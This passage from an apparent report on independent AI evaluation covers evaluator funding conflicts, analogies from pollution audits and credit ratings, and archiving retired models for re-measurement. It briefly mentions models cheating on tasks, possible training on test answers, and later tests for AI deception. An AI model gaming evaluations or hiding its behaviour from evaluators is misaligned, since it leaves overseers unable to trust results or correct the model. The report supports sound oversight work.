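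Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, the three dispute its explanation, and METR declined to comment. Companies normally keep employee matters confidential, and they have to be able to dismiss people who misuse private information. But a company that wanted to discourage contact with evaluators could give the same explanation and the same reason for not elaborating.

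The three say the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid. This seems likely, though nobody has measured it. Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, employees who hear that a colleague was fired over conversations with METR, but don't know what he said, may tell the next evaluator less, and the evaluator might never learn what they left out.

Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI didn't end the relationship. METR was among the four organisations in the November agreements, though its assignment was narrower than the one it had proposed. Whichever account is true, it would be useful to agree written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator before the work begins. Employees could speak freely within those rules, and the company would find it harder to invent a violation.

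## Whether an evaluator can be paid by the company it examines

A developer can also influence an evaluator through money. If the company behind Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, chooses and pays its own evaluator, it can hire a different one next year. Suppose the evaluator earns $1 million a year in profit from the company, and has a 90% chance of keeping the contract after a favourable report but only 60% after a harsh one. Giving an honest but harsh report would then cost the evaluator an expected $300,000 in the following year alone.

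Some evaluators would lose a client rather than soften a report. But even if no evaluator ever softens one, companies will tend to keep evaluators who are lenient by temperament, and those firms will grow. The problem is worse in AI because there are so few frontier developers that an evaluator might have only three clients, and it probably can't afford to lose one as an accountant with 200 could.

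### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit ratings are the usual warning against letting a company pay its evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that wanted to sell a bundle of mortgages to investors paid a rating agency to judge how safe the bundle was. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency went to another. Investors bought bundles of risky mortgages that carried the top rating, and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed.

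There is evidence that payment affected the ratings, though many other things also went wrong in 2008. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings were more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them. Neither study was an experiment, but both results are what one would expect if agencies were trying to please their customers.

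The comparison with AI holds in the most important respect, because the company being examined chooses the examiner and can replace it. It fails in at least two other respects. A bank needed a good rating to sell its securities to many investors, but no developer yet needs a good evaluation to sell a model. A developer that dislikes its evaluator can do without one, so it has less reason to shop around for a lenient report. This will change as evaluations gain legal force, for example when Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028.

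The other difference makes company-paid evaluation look riskier for AI than for credit ratings. Borrowers eventually repay or default, so a bad rating is usually exposed within a few years. A lenient judgement about the risk of an AI catastrophe might never be exposed, or might be exposed only by the catastrophe. Concern for reputation is therefore a weaker check on AI evaluators than it should have been on the rating agencies, which it didn't restrain very well.

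### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on the effect of changing these incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants likely to cause serious pollution have had to submit an audit every year. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in its air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

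The system was strict on paper. The board recertified auditors every two years and could withdraw the certificate of anyone who filed a false report. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Gujarat already had licensing, rotation and penalties, which make up much of what reformers now propose for AI.

People in the industry told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that disclosed their payments had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

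Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants into the new system and left 240 in the old one, and made four changes for the first group:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
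- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some plants in the old system, whose auditors didn't know their work might be verified. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the colleges measured at the same plants soon afterward.

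| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat checks for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

In the old system, auditors reported nearly three-quarters of plants as "just below" the limit, meaning between 75% and 100% of it, while the repeat checks found that 59% of plants were over the limit. The auditors appear to have been inventing readings low enough to be legal but not so low as to look suspicious. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

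The same audit firms reported more truthfully when they had a reason to, so better auditors joining the new system cannot fully explain its results. By the second year, 15 of the 34 firms were working in both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings across the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance in the new one.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. This makes sense because the board saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system,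 and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers reduce those plants' influence.

The experiment by Duflo and colleagues is excellent evidence that the whole package worked, but it doesn't show that central payment would work alone. They introduced assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, and say that they can't separate the effects. Reported pollution jumped at plants in the new system just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they hadn't randomised its timing, so something else might have contributed. They also argue that the parts depended on each other. If a central fund had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, plants could have kept looking for a lenient one. If auditors had earned more but nobody had checked their work, they could have kept the extra money without auditing more carefully.

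The results convinced Gujarat's board. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported this one, reported that the board was changing its rules to make audits independent.

An AI version would be harder to run. Competent people who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two competent evaluators may elicit different abilities from the same checkpoint, so a disagreement wouldn't show that either was dishonest. An AI evaluator also needs months to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because a regulator could punish them, but most AI evaluations don't yet go to anyone with that power.

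### METR and its donors

METR avoids the problem by refusing money from AI companies. It says it takes none from their executives either, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It has still found substantial funding elsewhere, announcing $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026, as Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports.

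An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the developer in other ways. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, subject to METR's approval of the final text. METR's free computing credit is less worrying than a fee, because it can't pay salaries and METR would gain little by being lenient to get more. But a developer could withdraw the credit, which would make the larger experiments very expensive. The simplest solution would be for developers to offer the same credit to every qualified evaluator on published terms.

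Donors can have conflicts of interest too. In September 2026 Kevin Bass, who writes a Substack newsletter, alleged that METR's funding ultimately comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose holdings include Anthropic shares. Protos, which reported the allegation, said it had not evaluated whether the claim was true. Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all the shares and that he does not personally benefit from them. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the grant-makers Bass named, said his organisation had not received the shares.

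Even if Bass is right about where the money comes from, the donations create a weaker conflict of interest than a contract would. Anthropic couldn't cancel them after a bad report, and a foundation that sells its shares for charity doesn't need any particular model to pass. But a foundation whose wealth depends on Anthropic would have more to give away if Anthropic prospered, so METR's readers should know about the connection. There is no evidence that a donor has changed any of METR's findings.

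Donors might also want an evaluator to find danger. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) campaigns for audits of frontier models and was founded by Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that it had raised $7.5 million and that its donors include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies. Brundage says the employees want more accountability. They may well be right about the risks, but an institute whose supporters believe AI is dangerous could find it awkward to report that a model is fairly safe. Evaluators can reduce this problem by having many donors, publishing their names and refusing grants that depend on particular findings.

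Some ties don't involve money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that under the rules for accountants METR would probably have to withdraw from examining Anthropic. An accountant, for example, can't normally audit someone she has lived with or dated. This standard is reasonable for individuals on a team, but applying it to the whole organisation might leave nobody qualified to do the work.

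METR's terms have improved since Gyges wrote. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*, adds that Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications, though it can still require redactions in a few narrow categories, such as customers' data and the design of its models. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and METR was then the only one in the top tier. An evaluator that takes no money from the developer can therefore get very good access if the developer is willing.

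### Anthropic and Accenture

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads Accenture's embedded evaluation of Anthropic. The work includes trying to make models misbehave and testing their safeguards. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

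Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces this preference to a policy framework Anthropic published in June. The article adds that the agreement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

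Accenture's business built on Anthropic's products may be a bigger conflict of interest than the evaluation fee. Accenture could easily survive without the contract, so in one way it is safer than a small laboratory that needs the money. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two firms' joint business group, announced in December 2025, involves about 30,000 Accenture staff, according to Anthropic. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe for companies to use, it would be criticising a product that Accenture, its parent company, sells to clients.

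Anthropic says that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform the evaluation. It probably will, and that is an advantage, but the same experience gives Accenture a reason to want favorable results. Accenture seems unlikely to meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other significant business.

Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting that its way of paying isn't the right one. The lack of a pooled fund explains why Anthropic had to pay an evaluator itself, but not why that evaluator had to be a business partner. Anthropic could have asked an outside body to choose the evaluator and still paid the bill.

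### FrontierMath and commercial evaluators

A company that pays for a test may also get to see it. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, it didn't disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. It disclosed the funding in December, around the time OpenAI announced an impressive score for its o3 model. Epoch then acknowledged that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier and that it should have pushed harder to be open, especially with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch was holding back a set of problems as a check.

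There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. But it could study the test in a way its rivals couldn't, and people who read the early scores had no way of knowing this. Disclosure on the first day would have let readers discount the results and let mathematicians decide whether to work on a project OpenAI was paying for. Disclosure would not have made the competition fair, because OpenAI would still have had the test problems.

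Commercial evaluators depend on developers more openly. LMArena (2026) says that it sells evaluations to AI companies and other businesses, and that it works with OpenAI, Google and xAI. These sales were running at more than $30 million a year in December 2025, less than four months after they began. LMArena also publishes the ranking on which the same companies compete.

The public casts the votes, so LMArena can't simply give a customer a better score. But LMArena writes the rules, including the one on private variants. Its customers benefit if that rule is generous, and LMArena benefits from keeping them happy. It may have chosen its rules on their merits, but people who use the ranking would have more reason to trust the rules if someone without customers wrote them.

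### Pooled fees and assigned evaluators

The most direct remedy is to have companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. Under a system proposed by Kalkar and colleagues, the law would require developers to pay into a common fund. A separately governed administrator would select an evaluator for each job through a committee whose members serve fixed terms. Licensed evaluators would bid by submitting a plan, and if several were suitable, the administrator could rotate the work among them. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the skills for the job, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

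The fund would pay in stages, as the evaluator collected data, handed over evidence and submitted a report. Evaluators wouldn't earn more for a favourable result, or for finding more faults, because a bounty for each fault would give them a reason to exaggerate. Gujarat's bonus avoided this problem by rewarding agreement with the repeat check, not high readings. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeating evaluations, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The proposal includes versions of the assignment, central payment and repeat checks that Duflo and colleagues tested.

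The precedents are incomplete. American listed companies pay compulsory fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its budget. This shows that a law can make an industry pay for its own supervision. But the fees pay for the body that inspects auditors, and companies still hire their own auditors. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the company under audit hired the auditor directly.

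Drug-review fees are a closer comparison for an AI fund. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. A company can't take its application to a reviewer it likes better, which removes the main problem with credit ratings. But an agency that gets much of its income from an industry may want to please that industry as a whole. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the agency negotiates with the companies beforehand. An AI fund could have the same weakness even if no single developer could influence it.

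*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that could begin without a law. Leading developers would each contribute 0.05% of what they invest in developing general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would be $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would help start it.

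Companies could set up a shared fund quickly, but one could leave after a bad report, and the others might then ask why they were still paying. If payments were linked to investment, the fund would grow when companies built faster and shrink when they slowed down, so evaluators would have a small financial interest in the race continuing. A fixed fee per model would avoid this.

The strongest objection to any pooled fund is that one administrator, rather than many developers, would choose the evaluators. If the administrator favours familiar firms or cheap methods, every developer gets the same poor evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues would also put the fund inside the body that licenses evaluators, though with separate governors, so an evaluator that fell out with that body could lose both its licence and its work. Published selection rules and an appeals process would help. On balance, the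 risk of a biased administrator seems worth taking, because a developer that selects its own examiner always has a conflict of interest.

British finance has a simpler arrangement. The Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a firm by an outside expert, known as a "skilled person". The regulator may appoint the expert itself, and the firm pays. This needs no pooled fund and would suit a single investigation after an incident. It requires a regulator with the authority to order the review, and sometimes the firm appoints the expert, so it again both chooses and pays its own examiner.

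### Trusts and public money

A developer could instead give up control of the money in advance. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what people may post on Meta's platforms. Meta put an initial $130 million, to fund six years, into a trust it can't revoke. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before anyone ends a contract early.

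A trust protects an evaluator well while the money lasts. Meta couldn't respond to an unwelcome decision by asking for its $130 million back. But the board relies on Meta for further payments, so its members have some reason to worry about losing the company's goodwill as the trust runs down. A developer could also choose friendly trustees at the start. A trust for AI evaluation would be more convincing if several developers funded it for a long period and none of them appointed the trustees.

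Public money can replace the developer's money, or at least reduce the developer's influence. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution affects health. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, both independently of the sponsors. This is a good model for research that government and industry both need to trust, such as research into whether a test of hacking ability measures the right thing. It is less clearly suited to judging one company's product shortly before launch, when that company has much more at stake.

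Taxpayers may reasonably object to paying for the inspection of some of the world's richest companies. A legislature can also cut the evaluator's budget when it dislikes the findings, so an evaluator funded by one government still depends on a single powerful funder. (The section on government evaluators discusses this problem.) Joint funding by government and companies is useful partly because neither can close the evaluator alone by withdrawing its money, though losing either source would hurt.

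### Limits on other business and on changing sides

One of the remaining, narrower remedies is to forbid an evaluator to sell other services to the company it examines. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. American law now restricts what else an auditor may sell to a company it audits.

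Banning evaluators from selling consulting to the companies they examine is easy to justify, but those companies would still pay the audit fee and could take it to another evaluator. The ban might also miss Accenture, whose main conflict is that it sells Anthropic's products to others. The rule would have to cover any significant business between evaluator and developer, as the AI Evaluator Forum's condition does. That would exclude many large companies that understand how businesses use AI, and leave more of the work to small organisations, which would be hurt more by losing a client.

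An evaluator may also hope to work for the developer, or may have worked there and still own its shares. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time after leaving. They also recommend rotating evaluators who work with a single company. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation achieves little if the company chooses the next auditor too, because every auditor then has a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

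A cooling-off period makes people wait before joining a company they have examined. In the United States, an accounting firm can't audit a company whose chief financial officer worked for the firm on its audit of the company during the previous year. A similar rule could prevent an evaluator from taking a senior job at a developer soon after approving its safeguards.

The objection is that AI evaluation needs people who know how developers work, and many of them learned this by working for one. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports her saying that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. Keeping every former employee out of the field for two years would make this shortage worse, and a ban on later jobs at developers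 might discourage people from becoming evaluators. It would be better if the two-year rule only stopped people from evaluating their own former employer. A researcher who had just left OpenAI could then evaluate Anthropic straight away, provided she had no shares in either.

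## Whether old models can be run again

An evaluator who takes no money from a developer can still lose access to the model she is studying, because the developer can switch it off. This especially affects anyone measuring progress over several years, because evaluators keep correcting their tests and improving their harnesses. If she can't run a 2024 model on the 2026 test, she can't tell how much of a newer model's higher score comes from changes to the test.

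METR and Epoch AI both revised well-known measurements in 2026. Some revisions required running old models again, while others required only good records.

### METR's re-measurements

METR has to infer a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. It gives the model a large set of tasks, records how often the model succeeds at each, and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person t minutes and the model's time horizon is h minutes, the curve gives the probability of success as

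1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the probability is one half. The number β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its time horizon. If β is 2, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks half as long as its time horizon.

METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the estimate to 320 minutes, about 11% higher, although the model had not changed. METR had enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It had also removed 15 old tasks and revised 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or a model could easily cheat. It had also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which UK AISI developed.

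METR also ran the old tasks on the new software and got an estimate of 270 minutes. On these figures, the new software lowered the estimate by about 7% and the new tasks then raised it by about 19%. Both percentages are imprecise because the interval around the 320-minute estimate runs from 170 to 729 minutes. METR attributes the revisions mainly to the new tasks and to chance. It could make this comparison only because it could still run Opus 4.5.

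The revision affected other models very differently.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | January 2026 suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's time horizon is about 59 times that of the later GPT-4 on the new suite, up from about 16 times on the old one. Someone who compared GPT-5's new figure with GPT-4's old one would get a ratio of 25, which doesn't match either suite. The revision also made recent progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the horizon's estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

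METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and others had been far behind the best models when they came out. METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so its trend since 2019 combines two methods of measurement. It had tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI deprecated them. It published its new estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet three weeks before Anthropic retired the model from its own platform.

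METR could make its next revision without access to any model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that until 3 March the fitting software had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. This raised the estimated time horizons of the strongest models, and the correction cut recent values by up to 20%. The formula needs only each task's length and the model's success rate on it, so METR could correct its estimates for models that developers had already switched off, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

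Saved results for each task also let METR check how much a headline figure depended on a few tasks. When it left out the tasks whose solutions were public, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop could have meant that the model had trained on the answers. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't, and METR found that most of the difference came from a handful of AI research tasks of a kind Opus 4.6 is generally good at. METR's explanation seems reasonable, though only someone with access to the training data could confirm Anthropic's statement.

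### The FrontierMath corrections

Saved answers can be enough, without running the models again, when the grader was at fault. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found faults affecting two of the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. The automatic grader was at fault for one problem, so Epoch graded the saved answers again and found that five models had answered it correctly.

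The other problem was itself misstated, so no model had seen the correct question and the saved answers were no use. Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and two solved it. Each problem was worth about 2 percentage points, so together the two faults could have lowered a model's score by about 4 points. Leaving out the weakest models was a sensible way to save effort, but their scores are now slightly less comparable with the others.

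A much larger correction followed. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked these findings, Epoch released a new version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models but their ranking stayed similar. The old version had therefore ranked models fairly well but measured their abilities less accurately. This would matter if a developer or regulator had tied a rule to a particular score, because a model could have passed the threshold months before the faulty test showed it.

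Better harnesses cause the same problem as better questions. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as much text to work with on each problem, because models were increasingly running out. It then reran some recent, high-performing models. Older models that it didn't rerun still have scores from tests that allowed a tenth as much text.

### What an archive has to contain

To repair or repeat a test years later, an evaluator needs more than the model and its score. A useful archive would contain:

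- The weights, or a guaranteed right to run them, along with the software that makes them work.
- The exact version of the model, including its safeguards and any hidden instructions from the developer.
- The harness, with its tools, memory features and limits on time and text.
- The prompts and test questions, word for word, including faulty versions that the evaluator later replaced.
- The raw outputs, which means every response and action in every attempt.
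- The scoring code and answer keys. If an AI model did the grading, the archive needs that model too, because its developer can also retire it.
- The random seeds, which are the numbers that start a computer's random choices, and the settings that control how varied the model's answers are.

Seeds are probably the least important item, since they don't always make a hosted model repeat its answer. Running each task several times protects better against luck. Other settings can be unavailable. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that its models from Claude 4.7 onward reject changes to "temperature", a common control on randomness. An evaluator who tested older Claude models at a non-default temperature can't test the newer ones the same way.

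Few published results come with this much information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. Where a developer and an outsider had reported comparable results, the developers supplied none of these details and the outsiders supplied 16.6%, too few to make most of their results repeatable.

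Even a complete archive can't fully recreate the conditions of release day. Weather forecasters have a similar problem with hindcasts, which are forecasts of past weather used to test a system. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (Aitken, Tippett and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for forecasts that help small farmers decide when to plant. One rule requires forecasters to disclose any differences between the system they tested and the one that will issue live forecasts, and to say how they expect those differences to affect performance. For example, a hindcast may start from a reconstruction of the atmosphere that nobody had at the time. If the live system then performs worse, a farmer who trusted the hindcast may plant too early and lose the crop.

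AI evaluators should adopt this rule for retrospective runs. Suppose an evaluator tests Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, three years after its release. She uses a harness that didn't exist at launch and a version of Heron without the filters that customers had. Heron may succeed at tasks it could never have done for a customer. Her result is useful for comparing Heron with a newer model in the same harness, but it would misrepresent how dangerous Heron was when the company sold it. If the test allows web searches, Heron might also find answers posted since its release. Ideally she would also run the original harness and report both scores.

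### How developers control the past

The developer decides how long anyone can repeat a test on a closed model. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, a year after releasing it. METR's January comparison listed six Claude models, and Anthropic had retired four of them from its own platforms by the end of August. On 30 September it announced that it would retire a fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 30 November. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, so some may remain available there longer.

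Sixty days' notice of a model's retirement is enough time to run an existing test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says an evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks. But the notice doesn't help an evaluator who discovers a fault in her test six months after the model is retired.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its public models for the company's lifetime, and to do the same for models in significant internal use from then on. Including internal models is valuable because a model may cause trouble inside a company without ever going on sale. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to keep a record of the interview alongside the weights.

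Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights improves on a policy that would allow deletion. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that it went beyond anything he had seen from other AI laboratories, but that finding a practical way to preserve access was still a large part of the job. The commitment doesn't entitle outsiders to run an old model, inspect its weights or check that Anthropic still has them. It also doesn't cover the training checkpoints that Apollo Research wants to examine, or the harnesses and filters used with a deployed model. If Anthropic failed, the commitment would end and somebody else would need to take over the archive.

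Anthropic has gone further for one model. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users of its chat service and to researchers and others who apply for API access, which it said it would grant liberally. But it made no such commitment for other models, and it chose Opus 3 partly because users were fond of it, while an evaluator might care more about an unpopular model that behaved badly.

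A model that is still on sale may not be the one an evaluator tested. The company can change its filters, its hidden instructions or the model that answers certain questions without changing the product's name. Anthropic's practice of passing some Fable 5 prompts to Opus 4.8 shows how much this can affect a score. Outsiders' records also name models inconsistently. Reuel and colleagues found a single OpenAI model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources. A dated name helps, but without the weights an outsider can't check that nothing behind it has changed. She can ask the model the same questions every month and look for a shift in its answers, which may reveal that something changed but usually not what.

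### Keeping only the outputs

The cheapest archive stores what models wrote and did, but not the models themselves. Evaluators can start one now. It would support corrections like METR's in March and Epoch's repair of its grader, and it would let other researchers look for cheating that the original evaluator missed.

Saved outputs create fewer security problems than saved weights, but a record of a successful hacking test may contain a working attack, and a transcript from a biology test may contain instructions nobody should publish. Transcripts also include the test questions, and a developer could train its next model on those questions. An archive could publish the scores and restrict the transcripts to approved researchers. METR publishes data from its time-horizon tests, while Epoch directs readers of FrontierMath to the logs for its few public problems.

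The main limitation of transcripts is that evaluators can't use them to ask a model new questions. If evaluators invent a much better test for deception in 2028, they won't be able to run it on a model if only its 2026 answers remain. Developers may also withhold the model's raw reasoning from outsiders, so the archive might lack evidence of why the model behaved as it did.

### Open-weight reference models

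Evaluators can also keep models whose weights anyone may download. Whenever they change a test, they can run these models on both versions and see how much the scores move. No developer has to agree, and no company's retirement schedule can interrupt the work. An archive of this kind adds almost nothing to the risk of misuse, because criminals can already download the same weights and remove the safeguards. (Releasing the weights in the first place is a different matter, since nobody can recall them afterwards.)

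METR's revision shows that one reference model wouldn't be enough. The same change of method cut one GPT-4 estimate by more than half and raised GPT-5's by more than half. If METR had kept only the old GPT-4 and used the change in its score to adjust GPT-5's, it would have lowered GPT-5's score instead of raising it. Evaluators would need several reference models of different strengths, including some close to the best closed models. These would show how the test had changed, but evaluators still wouldn't know how a particular retired model would perform on the new one.

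Running an open model can also be difficult. When Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2, it used the hosting company Fireworks for data security. The model did as well there as on its developer's own service, but requests failed so often that Epoch used only a random sample of 100 problems from the easier tiers. METR also has to find a host that runs an open model correctly and keeps no copy of the private tasks. An evaluator with enough computers could run the models itself, but most universities couldn't afford to do this for the largest ones.

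### Weights at the developer, with guaranteed access

For closed models, the least disruptive design would leave the weights with the developer but give qualified evaluators a right to run them. The weights would stay behind the company's defences, and its engineers would know how to run them. Evaluators could work through a restricted connection that records every request. Modern attackers may easily defeat old safeguards, so limiting access to approved people would be wise even if the model was once available to the public.

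Developers will object to the cost, which is Anthropic's stated reason for retiring models. But an archive needn't serve the public. In a comment on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a reader suggests that most of the expense comes from answering millions of users, and that running an old model once a month would take very little computing if reinstalling its software wasn't too difficult. The reader is probably right about the computing, but the software could be harder, because a company may have replaced the chips and programs it built the model for. A fixed period of access each year, booked in advance, would at least make the work predictable.

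The evaluator would also need to know that the company was running the right model. On release day, the developer could publish a hash of the file containing the model's weights, a short string calculated from the file's contents that would change if anyone altered them. Aitken and colleagues suggest the same technique for commercial weather forecasters who don't want to reveal their predictions immediately. Years later, an inspector could calculate the hash again. A match would show that the company had kept the file but not that it had loaded that file for the test, so the evaluator should also repeat some old prompts and compare the answers with her records.

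Outside evaluators can't count on rerunning old models if the developer can refuse access. A contract might guarantee access for a few years, but the developer could decline to renew it after an embarrassing finding. A legal duty would be stronger, and the law could set a minimum period and allow refusal only on stated security grounds. But it might not help much if the developer went bankrupt and nobody paid to keep its computers running.

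### Depositing a copy with a third party

A trusted outside body could hold a second copy of the weights, an arrangement known as escrow. The copy could survive the developer's bankruptcy, and evaluators could use it without asking the developer each time. Aitken and colleagues recommend escrow for commercial forecasts too, but weights are much more dangerous to store than old forecasts, because a thief could run the model indefinitely and train away its safeguards. An institution that held every leading developer's models would be a very attractive target.

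Making the deposit both secure and usable would be expensive. Storing the files is relatively easy, but to test the models, the custodian would need powerful computers, protection against spies and its own employees, and staff who understood each company's software. Developers would also have to hand over some of their methods for running models efficiently, which they may consider as valuable as the weights.

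A delay before deposit would weaken the commercial objection, because a five-year-old model is unlikely to be worth much to a rival. It would do less to prevent misuse, because if a model can help somebody make a biological weapon in 2026, it will probably still be able to in 2031, even if newer models are much more capable.

It would be safer to deposit an encrypted copy of the model with one institution and give the key to another. A thief would then have to break into both. The two institutions could agree in advance to open the copy only on secure computers, and only if the developer went out of business or unlawfully refused access. This would be too slow for routine testing, which makes more sense to do through access at the developer, but the model would survive if the company collapsed.

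## Whether published results are complete and calibrated

An archive is useful to researchers who can open it, but most people see only the published report. A report can mislead even when every number in it is correct, if other results were left out or the conclusions are stronger than the data support. Developers and outside evaluators can both make these mistakes.

### No failures in 300 trials

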